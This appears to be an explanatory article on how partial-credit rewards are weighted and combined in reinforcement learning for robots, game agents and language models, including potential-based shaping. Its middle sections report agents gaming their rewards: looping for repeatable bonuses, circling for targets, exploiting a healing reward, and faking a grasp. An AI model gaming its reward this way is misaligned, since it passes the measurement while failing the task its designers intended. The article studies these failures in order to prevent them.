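# Who decides how much partial credit each subgoal is worth

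## What is partial credit, and why do learning systems need it?

Partial credit is reward that a learning system receives for completing part of a task, whether or not it completes the whole. The term is used here for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that rates the result, and is trained to make highly rated behavior more likely. The simplest approach is to reward only the finished task, but on long tasks the system often learns slowly this way or not at all. Designers therefore divide the task into parts and reward each one, using amounts that they choose themselves or get from a dataset or another model.

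*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating a robot's progress from video, divides a two-armed robot's task of folding a T-shirt into five stages: grab the shirt from the pile, move it to the center, flatten it, fold it, and put the folded shirt into a corner. An untrained robot can do almost none of this. It closes its grippers on air, or picks the shirt up and drops it.

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the start of an introduction to reinforcement learning, supplies the standard vocabulary for describing what happens next. A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment: where the arms are, how the cloth lies. An *action* is what the system does in that state, such as closing a gripper. The *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions, usually a neural network, and training consists of adjusting that network. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode,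 meaning one attempt from start to finish, and training tries to raise it. A common version of the return includes a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how late it comes:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.37 to the return if it arrives after 100 steps, and less than 0.01 if it arrives after 500.

### Why a reward at the end teaches slowly

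A reward is *sparse* when it comes only at the end of a task and *dense* when it comes at many points along the way. Suppose a robot acting nearly at random gets through each of the five shirt stages one time in ten, which is an optimistic assumption. It then puts away a folded shirt about once in 100,000 attempts. Under a sparse reward, the other 99,999 attempts all score zero. An attempt that flattened the shirt perfectly scores the same as one that never touched it, so the robot can't learn from the reward which was better. If the designer also rewards the grab, one attempt in ten earns a reward the robot can learn from. The robot gets better at grabbing, reaches the next stage more often, and begins to collect information about that stage too.

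*Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that, as in the one-in-ten example, the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the length of the task, so successes are rare even for goals fairly close to the starting point. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the system may also settle into familiar behavior that earns nothing and never reach the states that lead to reward.

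More reward does not always help, though. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) define reward density as the share of all possible transitions between states that give more than the base reward, which is typically zero. They built a small environment with 101 transitions, 3 of them rewarded, and then disabled up to four of the unrewarded ones. Density rose because the same three rewarded transitions now made up a larger share of the total, but random exploration reached the exit less often.

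The placement of the rewards mattered more. In another of Molinghen and Lenaerts's environments, a team of simulated agents had to get past lasers to reach the exits, with each agent blocking the beam of its own color so that the others could cross, but crossing a laser earned no reward. MASER and HAVEN, two algorithms that look for subgoals on their own, did no better there than an ordinary baseline, yet both completed the task once crossings were rewarded. On a second map, Molinghen and Lenaerts rewarded the team the first time each agent crossed each laser, and learning sped up markedly. They then delayed the reward by one to four steps. Longer delays produced worse policies, although the density of rewards stayed the same.

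These small grid-worlds differ from a laundry robot's task, but they suggest that partial credit helps most when it comes promptly after the learner completes a necessary stage. A misplaced bonus may do nothing, or may teach a robot to go back and collect it again.

### Groups of wrong answers

The same difficulty arises in training language models. The simplest way to reward a model for solving a mathematics problem is to have a program compare its final answer with the correct one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) calls this *outcome supervision*, because the feedback concerns only the final result. Under *process supervision*, the model gets feedback on each step of its reasoning. Outcome supervision is easy to automate where a program can check answers, but it gives full marks to a right answer reached by wrong reasoning and nothing to a solution that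 is sound until the last line.

Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question several times (64 times in that work), and a scorer gives each answer a reward. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). For example, four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

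If all four answers are wrong, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves this for any group whose rewards are equal, including a group of correct answers. If each answer has probability p of being correct and a group has G answers, the probability that the group contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this formula to explain why hard questions often provide no training signal. For groups of eight, the probability is more than 99 percent when the model answers correctly half the time, under 8 percent when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and under 1 percent when it succeeds once in a thousand.

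Partial credit breaks the tie. If the same four wrong answers earn 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 according to how far each one got, the mean is 0.2 and the advantages are about +1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. Training can then proceed, but it makes the highest-scoring wrong answer more likely. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that a failed attempt should never receive a positive signal, and that GRPO gives it one whenever it scores above the group average, which is common early in training and on hard tasks. When every answer in a group is wrong, the partial-credit scheme alone determines which one the model learns to imitate.

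The practical benefit of the extra signal is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,758 mathematics problems that it mostly failed. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong one earned up to 0.5, in proportion to the estimated share of its steps that came before the first error. Accuracy on a standard test reached 75.7 percent, against 75.3 percent for training with the answer key alone. That gap is well within the noise, because they got scores almost a full point apart when they tested one unchanged model twice.

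*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reports a more discouraging result. The paper used a graph-search puzzle that the starting model never solved, and tested recent methods that offered dense rewards, incentives for diverse answers or finer assignment of credit. None of these methods got the model to start learning. Adding easier puzzles to the training set did, with no change to the algorithm. Partial credit is therefore one of several remedies for sparse reward, and it does not work reliably.

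### Cut, weight and combination rule

Every partial-credit scheme contains three separate choices: where to cut the task, what weight each part gets, and how the parts combine into a single number. The usual combination rule is a normalized weighted sum. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it in this form:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the attempt completed that part and 0 if it did not, and each w is that part's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable across tasks with different numbers of parts. An ordinary right-or-wrong check is the special case with one part.

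For the T-shirt, Chen and colleagues gave the five stages shares of 5, 5, 25, 55 and 10 percent, the average portion of time that each took in human demonstrations. They also made a second cut, into eight stages, which splits the folding into five motions and gives the first two folds 15 and 13 percent. Suppose that a designer pays each share when the robot completes the stage. A robot that flattens the shirt, folds in both sides and then jams earns 0.35 under the five-stage cut, because "fold the T-shirt" remains unfinished. Under the eight-stage cut it earns 0.63. The cloth on the table is the same. (Chen and colleagues let progress rise smoothly within each stage, which softens the jump.)

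How the parts are combined can matter even more than how the task is divided. The robot experiments in *RARM* (2026) include a similar task with three stages: fold one side across, rotate the shirt by 45 degrees, and fold again. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed all three in order and the shirt ended up inside a target area, so a half-folded shirt was a failure. This rule produced a test score, but a designer could also use it as a training reward, and the jammed robot would then get no credit. Giving credit for a group of parts only when all of them are complete is called *conjunctive* aggregation, while the weighted sum is *additive*.

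A mathematical solution or proof has no gripper movements to mark where one step ends and the next begins, so researchers have to devise the boundaries. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line and treated each line break as a boundary. Human labelers then marked every step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful, and it let the researchers deliberately put off deciding how much credit such steps should get by counting them as right or wrong later. A *process reward model*, which has learned to score individual steps, estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.10 give a product of 0.09, whereas their average is 0.90.

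*PRISM* (2026) uses the same three labels but averages the step scores, giving a correct step full credit, a neutral step half and an incorrect step none. The total stays below 0.3 if the final answer is wrong, however good the steps look, and is at least 0.5 if the answer is right. A long solution with one fatal error near the start could therefore score close to zero under Lightman and colleagues' scheme but quite well under *PRISM*'s if it still reached the right answer. Lightman and colleagues used their score to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, but the choice of rule affects the ranking in the same way for both uses.

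Medical advice often has neither stages nor a single right answer, so designers divide the quality of the answer into weighted requirements instead. Each requirement is a *criterion*, and the full list is a *rubric*. A *judge*, here a language model, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), traces the term "rubric" to educational measurement. Its largest medical example is HealthBench, for which physicians wrote 48,562 yes-or-no criteria.

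A rubric for a question about sudden chest pain might give 5 points for advice to call an ambulance, 3 for a list of other warning signs and 2 for plain language. A reply that lists the warning signs in plain language but leaves out the ambulance earns 5 of the 10 points, a score of 0.5. A reply full of jargon that only advises calling an ambulance gets the same score. The weighted sum permits *compensation*, in which an answer makes up for a missed criterion by satisfying others, and the weights determine how much each criterion can make up for. A designer who finds this unacceptable can require the ambulance advice for any credit at all, or can let the judge decide how to combine the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues tried the second option as an alternative to the sum. Their judge read the whole rubric and returned one overall mark from 1 to 10. Any trade-offs between the criteria happened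 inside the model, without a formula that anyone could inspect.

Rubrics are useful for training because they separate answers that a pass-or-fail check would lump together. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) describes weighted criteria as a partial-credit signal for this reason. Ten yes-or-no criteria can produce as many as 1,024 different rewards, while a single check produces two. Early in training, when nearly every answer is flawed, the intermediate values rank bad, partial and nearly complete answers. However, GRPO receives only the total. Two answers with equal totals get equal advantages, whichever criteria they met, so training would reinforce the two chest-pain replies equally.

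The weights usually come from people, data or models. An engineer or a physician can write them down. A program can compute them from records of the task, as with the time shares for the T-shirt. A language model can also draft the criteria and their weights, sometimes for thousands of questions at once. Agnihotri and Kapoor list several companies that already use rubrics to train their leading models. For Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the judge writes its own rubric before it ranks the candidate answers. For DeepSeek-V4, the model in training also serves as the judge.

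## How have stage bonuses misled robots and game-playing agents?

A stage bonus misleads a learning system when some behavior other than finishing the task earns more reward, or earns nearly as much and is far easier to learn. The documented failures fall into four types. The system may collect one bonus repeatedly. It may gain reward for progress without losing any when it moves backward. It may pass the test for a stage without doing what the designer intended. Or the bonus for a stage may be so large that trying to finish the task isn't worth the risk. The best-known cases date from 1998 to 2017, but papers from 2025 and 2026 report the same kinds of problems.

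### Bonuses that can be collected again

The simplest case is a soccer robot that was supposed to score goals. Beginners rarely score, so its designers added a reward for getting to the ball. Adding intermediate rewards like this is called *shaping*. Parr (2024) recounts in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, that the robot learned to "vibrate" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tried to score. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had told the story in a 1999 paper.

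Parr gives no amounts, but suppose a goal is worth 1 and a touch is worth 0.01. A robot that touches the ball ten times a second would collect as much reward in ten seconds as it would by scoring. Cutting the touch reward to a tenth would only lengthen that time to 100 seconds. The problem comes more from the combination rule, which adds up every touch without limit, than from the weight. Molinghen and Lenaerts avoided this by giving each laser-crossing bonus only once.

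In the boat-race case, the researchers used the score built into the game CoastRunners instead of choosing the bonuses themselves. Most human players aim to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, yet its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

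DeepMind (2020) calls the targets in the boat race a shaping reward that changed the best policy. This implies that the targets were added to a reward for finishing, but OpenAI mentions no such reward in its account. If the targets are the only source of points, halving their value halves every score and leaves the agent's ranking of strategies unchanged, so no choice of weight could have fixed the problem. The targets were the wrong subgoals, because hitting one in the lagoon brings the boat no closer to the finish line. Since there was no limit on the points the agent could collect from them, staying in the lagoon scored more than finishing the race.

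### Progress rewarded, regress free

In Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, because it gained reward while heading toward the goal and lost none while heading away.

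Retellings sometimes describe a different bonus. Parr's slides describe a reward for staying balanced, which builds up until it outweighs the reward for arriving. The original passage, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, instead attributes the problem to a missing penalty, since the combination rule counted gains but not losses.

Klassen also gives an example in which a bicycle travels along a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move along the row, forward or backward, has a reward of -1, and the final move into the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move along the row. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still loses 1, so each trip forward and back adds 1 to the total. Without discounting, the bicycle can always increase its total reward by making one more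 trip before finishing.

With discounting, whether the bonus does harm depends on the discount factor, γ. For a bicycle at the far end of the row, when γ is 0.99, shuttling forever is worth about 51 and riding straight to the goal about 103, so the bonus does no harm. When γ is 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501 and the direct ride about 106, so the agent earns more by shuttling than by reaching the goal. Few people would think of the discount factor as part of the reward, but changing it can make a safe bonus weight harmful.

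The remedy in Klassen's example is to subtract 3 for each backward move. A trip forward and back then loses 2 overall, as it did before the bonus. A theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell extends this idea to every possible loop.

A recent game-playing agent had a reward with the same gap. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player walks from town to town and fights battles with a team of creatures. The agents had to complete the early part of the story, about a fifth of the full game. They received a reward of 2 for each completed event, such as winning a trainer battle or taking a step in a quest, and 0.005 for each new map position. For healing, they received 2.5 times the fraction of health restored, summed across the team.

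The reward scheme gave agents a reward for healing but no penalty for taking damage. Agents earned 2.5 for restoring one creature from zero to full health, more than for winning a battle, and could earn the reward again if the creature was injured again. Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur reached the first milestone, Mt. Moon, in 94 percent of attempts, but never reached the second, Cerulean City. Pleines and colleagues attribute this to the agents exploiting the healing reward. Agents in their other main experiments reached Cerulean City in 53 to 93 percent of attempts under the same reward. A reward scheme can therefore seem sound until a change as minor as a different starting character reveals a flaw.

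### Stage tests that can be passed another way

A designer also has to decide how a program will recognize that a robot has reached a stage. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm earned 0.125 for having its fingers close to the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimeters above the table, reasoning that it could be there only if the arm was holding it.

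While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues found the arm flipping the brick over. The program had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Flipping a brick can raise one part of it without lifting the whole brick off the table, so the arm could earn credit for a grasp it had not made. Changing the 0.25 reward for grasping would not have helped, because the error was in the program's test for a grasp.

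Newer systems often judge stages from camera images, which gives them more ways to be wrong. In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that a gripper may fill only a small part of the image, so they added a separate network that must confirm a stable grasp before the robot gets credit for any later stage. The system also resets its stage estimate to the beginning if the images look too unlike the expert demonstrations. Their method learned faster than several alternatives across 14 simulated tasks. But both safeguards are trained networks, and a robot might learn to exploit their errors too.

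Removing the intermediate tests can be worse. In *FlowDPG* (2026), a real robot had to open a case, handle its pods, close it and put it back in place. The full reward gave credit for progress within each stage, for finishing each stage and for finishing the task. With only the final bonus, the robot often skipped the pods and placed the unopened case directly. A closed case in the gripper looks much the same before and after the work, and the reward no longer distinguished the two. This version's score for how much of the stage sequence it covered fell to 60 percent, below that of the imitation-learned policy it had started from.

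### Stages that pay more than finishing

Popov and colleagues' arm also failed in a way unrelated to the grasp test. It held the brick without stacking it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. The arm earned these rewards at every time step rather than once per stage, and each episode lasted 150 steps.

In a version with only the grasping and stacking rewards and no discounting, an arm that holds the brick for the remaining 50 steps earns 12.5, while one that stacks it immediately earns 50. Stacking is the better policy for an arm that can do it, but a beginner usually can't. If a failed attempt drops the brick and earns nothing more, trying is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than one time in four. That break-even chance is the ratio of the grasping weight to the stacking weight, 0.25 to 1. The weights can therefore block learning even when they don't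 change the best policy.

When Popov and colleagues gave an arm separate rewards for reaching, grasping and stacking a brick, it did not learn to get past grasping. They then added rewards that changed smoothly with distance, including one that rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm brought the brick toward the stacking site, and the arm learned the full task. Hovering over the site now earned twice as much reward as an ordinary grasp, so the arm lost more when a release failed. The smooth reward presumably helped because it also led the arm to a place where a release was more likely to succeed.

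They also trained the arm without partial credit, rewarding only the finished stack. This worked because they began episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the arm often started close to success.

*FlowDPG* (2026) supports the idea that a progress reward needs a separate bonus for completion. When it removed the bonus for completing each stage but kept the smooth progress reward, training did not strongly favor finishing a stage over hovering near its end. The robot's coverage of the stage sequence was 76 percent.

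Pleines and colleagues trained agents to play Pokémon with different rewards for reaching new map positions. Without this reward, the agents reached none of the milestones. With ten times the usual reward, they explored almost exclusively, avoided battles and menus to save steps, and rarely beat the first major opponent. One completed event was worth 400 new positions at the original weight and 40 at the higher weight. Nothing else in the reward had changed, so this is a clear example of a bad weight.

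Careful weighting has not made such agents reliable. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that agents trained on the same game with heavy shaping often repeat actions, use menus pointlessly or wander without making progress. *PokeRL* adds several mechanisms to stop loops and repeated button presses, even for goals as modest as leaving the player's house and winning the first battle.

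Robotics researchers have tried to avoid over-rewarding partial progress by fixing the scale of the rewards. *DenseReward* (2026) keeps the total reward for progress comparable to the reward for completing the task, and policies trained this way matched or beat those trained on completion alone. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, a robot on the last of five stages receives at least 0.8 per step, and success earns 1. This favors finishing only if the robot keeps receiving the success reward after it finishes. If the episode ended at the first success, the robot could earn more by waiting two steps on the last stage than by finishing at once.

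### OpenAI Five's reward table

Heavy shaping by hand can nonetheless work very well. OpenAI Five was a system that played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's main building. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published its full list of weights. These are some of them:

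| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---:|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Change in health, as a fraction of the maximum | 2 | The hero affected |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |
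| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero out of place |

Team members wrote the table at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and changed it little afterward. It gives a larger reward for destroying a barracks than for winning, but several features kept this from causing the failures described above.

The most valuable stages are steps toward victory, and a team can't destroy the same barracks twice. Two-thirds of the reward for a building comes gradually as it loses health, and the last third comes when it falls, which gives the team a reason to finish it off. Unlike in Pokémon, heroes lose reward when they are hurt as well as gaining it when they heal, so they can't profit by getting hurt and healing. The program also subtracts the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so a team gains nothing by gathering gold only as fast as its opponents.

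The −0.6 penalty for killing an enemy corrects for double counting. A kill already brings a large reward through gold and experience, and the penalty reduces that total but leaves it positive.

Every reward except the one for winning also shrank by a factor of 0.6 every ten minutes. Berner and colleagues did this because heroes become so powerful that the late game would otherwise dominate training. The decay also reduced the value of stages relative to victory. A barracks was worth about 2.2 after 20 minutes and about 0.8 after 40, while a win was still worth 5.

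These checks did not prevent every problem. At one point the five heroes began moving as a group along one of the three lanes that connect the bases, fighting whoever they met. This earned more in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The developers then assigned heroes to lanes and added the wrong-lane penalty, though a later experiment suggested that the change had little benefit. They could recognize such problems because they watched the games and measured each version's skill by its wins and losses against earlier versions, not by the shaped reward.

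The shaping mainly sped up learning. In a small experiment with rewards only for winning and losing, the system still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but it needed far more practice. The shaped reward also never matched winning exactly. While debugging, one team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55 percent of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because the change left the shaped reward about the same.

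## When do stage bonuses leave the best behavior unchanged?

A stage bonus of any size leaves the best behavior unchanged if the system loses the bonus again on leaving the stage or ending the attempt. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its *potential*. Each move from s to a next state s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward, the amount

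F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a state with a clearly higher potential brings a bonus, and moving back brings a penalty. This method is *potential-based shaping*.

The theorem has two parts. First, a policy is best after F is added to the reward exactly when it was best before. Second, no other bonus attached to moves between states has this property in every environment. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had published a version of the first part in 1975. The 1999 paper added the second part and traced well-known failures of shaping, such as the circling bicycle, to bonuses that lacked the form of F.

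### A loop worth more than the goal

A task with three states shows the difference. The system starts at S, and its only move is to a midpoint, M. From M it can return to S or move to the goal, G, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9. Going straight to the goal is worth 0.9, because the reward comes on the second move, and looping between S and M forever is worth nothing.

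Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for each entry to M. Going straight is now worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. A system that loops forever enters M on its first, third and fifth moves and so on, and collects

0.3 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.58

The best policy is therefore never to finish. Looping has a higher return than finishing whenever the bonus b exceeds about 0.21, where b / 0.19 equals b + 0.9.

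Now suppose the designer sets Φ(M) to 0.3 and the other two potentials to 0. The rewards for each move become:

| Move | Task reward alone | With a bonus of 0.3 | With Φ(M) = 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| S to M | 0 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| M to S | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| M to G | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

Going straight is worth 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.9. One trip around the loop is worth 0.27 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0, so any number of trips is also worth 0. Both totals are the same as with the task reward alone. They would also be the same if Φ(M) were 100, because the system would gain 90 on entering M and lose 100 on leaving it, which is discounted to 90.

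### Why the extra rewards cancel

The same cancellation happens along any path. Over an attempt of n moves, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The system gains the potential of each intermediate state on arrival and loses it on departure. The factor γ makes the two amounts equal after discounting, so they cancel, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. The starting potential, Φ(s₀), is the same whatever the system does. The final term is zero if the last state has a potential of zero. In a task that never ends, it shrinks toward zero as n grows, provided the potentials stay within fixed limits. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same.

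Klassen sets out the same result for individual actions. An action's value is the expected return from taking it now and then following a given policy. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s). At M in the example, going to G is worth 1 and returning to S before going straight is worth 0.81. Shaping with Φ(M) = 0.3 lowers these values to 0.7 and 0.51, so the gap is still 0.19. Because the identity holds for every policy, a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 0.05 short under the task reward.

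Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, points out that individual moves in a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, as the move from S to M does here. The theorem rules out only a policy that raises its total by looping, though people sometimes summarize it as saying that a loop earns no shaping reward.

### What "no other form" means

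The second claim means that for any bonus outside the potential form, there is some environment in which the bonus makes a worse policy look best. It does not mean that every ordinary bonus does harm.

With a bonus of 0.2 for entering M, going straight is worth 1.1 and looping about 1.05, so the best behavior doesn't change. But if the reward at the goal is 0.9 instead of 1, going straight is worth only 1.01 and looping is better. No potential that is zero at the goal could produce these bonuses. The move from M to G has no bonus, so Φ(M) would have to be 0. The move from M to S has none either, so Φ(S) would also have to be 0. The bonus for moving from S to M would then be 0, not 0.2.

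A designer who knows the task reward, the possible moves and the discount factor can check whether a particular bonus leaves the best behavior unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterizes every change to the reward that preserves the best policies in one given task, and this set is larger than the set of potential-based changes. With a potential-based bonus, the designer doesn't need to know any of these things. This matters for a kitchen robot, because nobody can write down how every movement changes the room.

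### Turning stage weights into a potential

A designer can convert stage weights into a potential by setting Φ to the total weight of the stages completed so far. For the T-shirt robot, the time shares of the five stages give a potential of 0 at the start, then 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.90 as the robot completes the first four stages. Putting the folded shirt away earns the task reward of 1 and ends the attempt, so the potential returns to 0.

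Without discounting, a successful robot receives 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.55 for the first four stages and 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 for the last. It would receive the same rewards if the designer gave it each stage's share directly. The two schemes differ only when something goes wrong. A robot that crumples a flattened shirt loses 0.25. A robot that flattens the shirt and then jams loses all 0.35 it has received when the attempt ends, which leaves it with a total of zero. Under this form of partial credit, a robot keeps the credit only if it finishes the task.

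The state must include a record of which stages the system has completed. Klassen describes an example in which an agent on a grid has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state includes the number of flags collected, n, and the potential is

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

where t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly from the start. If t is 50, each flag raises the potential by 10. The weight of a flag is thus an estimate of the work it saves.

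Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler rule in which the potential is a constant times the number of subgoals achieved. They proved that the best policy stays the same when the potential depends on the history of visited states, because the next action cannot change that history. They got the subgoals from human participants and tested the rule in a four-room maze, a pinball game and a task where a robot picks up an object. The rule sped up learning more than the alternatives they tried.

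One of those alternatives gave a high potential to the subgoal states and none to the states that followed. This works poorly because an agent that reaches a doorway earns the bonus and then loses it one step later, even if it is walking toward the goal. Counting completed subgoals avoids this, since the agent keeps its credit until the attempt ends.

### Endings and changing weights

Designers can easily miss the requirement that the potential be zero at the end, because they most want to give high scores to states near the goal. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with zero potential, entering the first goal gives a total of 1,000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the goal with no reward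 looks better whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The potential of the last state stays in the return because the system never leaves that state, so no later step subtracts it.

Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final move. This does not work either, because a designer could give the same misleading potentials to the states just before the two goals. Setting the final potential to zero works because the last move then takes back all the shaping reward accumulated so far.

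The rule also applies when a program stops an attempt after a fixed number of steps. If the T-shirt robot runs out of time with the shirt flat on the table, that state counts as the end, and its potential must be zero for that attempt. The state's potential can still be 0.35 as usual in another attempt where the robot continues from it.

For tasks that never end, the potentials must stay bounded. With γ at 0.9, a potential that doubled at each step would make the leftover term grow by a factor of 1.8 per step instead of shrinking to zero. Scoring states by the share of work completed avoids this problem.

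Designers also change weights during training, for instance to reduce help as the system improves. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the extra reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where Φₜ is the potential in force at step t. The system must repay the amount it received on arrival, even if the designer has changed the potential in the meantime. Suppose the designer cuts Φ(M) from 0.3 to 0.1 while the system is at M. It gained 0.27 on arriving, and leaving should cost it 0.3. If the program charged only 0.1, the round trip would leave the system 0.18 ahead.

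This kind of mismatch can happen by accident because many learning programs store past moves and train on them again. Bahrpeyma warns that updating only the arrival potential in a stored move breaks the cancellation. Updating both potentials preserves it, but each update then slightly changes the problem the system trains on. When the potential depends on the learner's changing estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger system that includes the learner's internal state, and does not necessarily hold for the original task. This matters for newer methods that revise the potential during training, including some that get it from a vision-language model.

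### Bonuses paid only once

A simpler way to stop loops is to give each bonus only once per attempt, as Molinghen and Lenaerts did for laser crossings. But a bonus given once can still change which route is best.

Suppose one route from S reaches the goal in two moves, and another takes four, entering M on the first. With γ at 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9 and the long one 0.73. A single bonus of 0.3 for entering M raises the long route to 1.03, so the best policy now takes the detour. Any bonus above 0.171 has this effect. A potential of 0.3 at M would leave the long route at 0.73, because the penalty for leaving M would cancel the bonus for entering it.

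A stage bonus can change which policy scores highest even if every successful route passes through the stage. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, without discounting. A cautious policy always reaches stage M but reaches the goal in only 50 percent of attempts, while a bolder policy reaches M in 60 percent and the goal in 55 percent. The bolder policy is better at the task, but with a one-time bonus of 0.3 for reaching M, the cautious policy averages 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and the bolder one 0.18 + 0.55 = 0.73. The cautious policy scores higher because all of its failed attempts still earn the bonus.

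Giving a bonus only once in all of training is less risky than giving it once per attempt. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues about potentials that depend on the learner's entire history. If such a potential never falls and has an upper limit, the learner's policy comes within any chosen margin of the best after enough training. Intuitively, this happens because the learner runs out of new bonuses to collect.

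### How the potential affects learning

The theorem concerns the best policy, which a system in training hasn't found yet. The potential can speed up the search for that policy, slow it down, or make it fail within the time available.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for systems that keep a table of estimated action values, adding a potential has the same effect as removing the shaping and starting each action's estimate in state s at Φ(s) instead of the usual zero. In the three-state example, an unshaped system that starts with a value of 0.3 for both actions at M computes a value of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 when it first moves there from S. The shaped system receives the same 0.27 as a reward. The two systems make the same corrections throughout training, and they behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values within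 a state. A potential is a first guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually corrects a bad guess. Bahrpeyma cautions that this exact equivalence doesn't extend to every learning rule or to neural networks in general.

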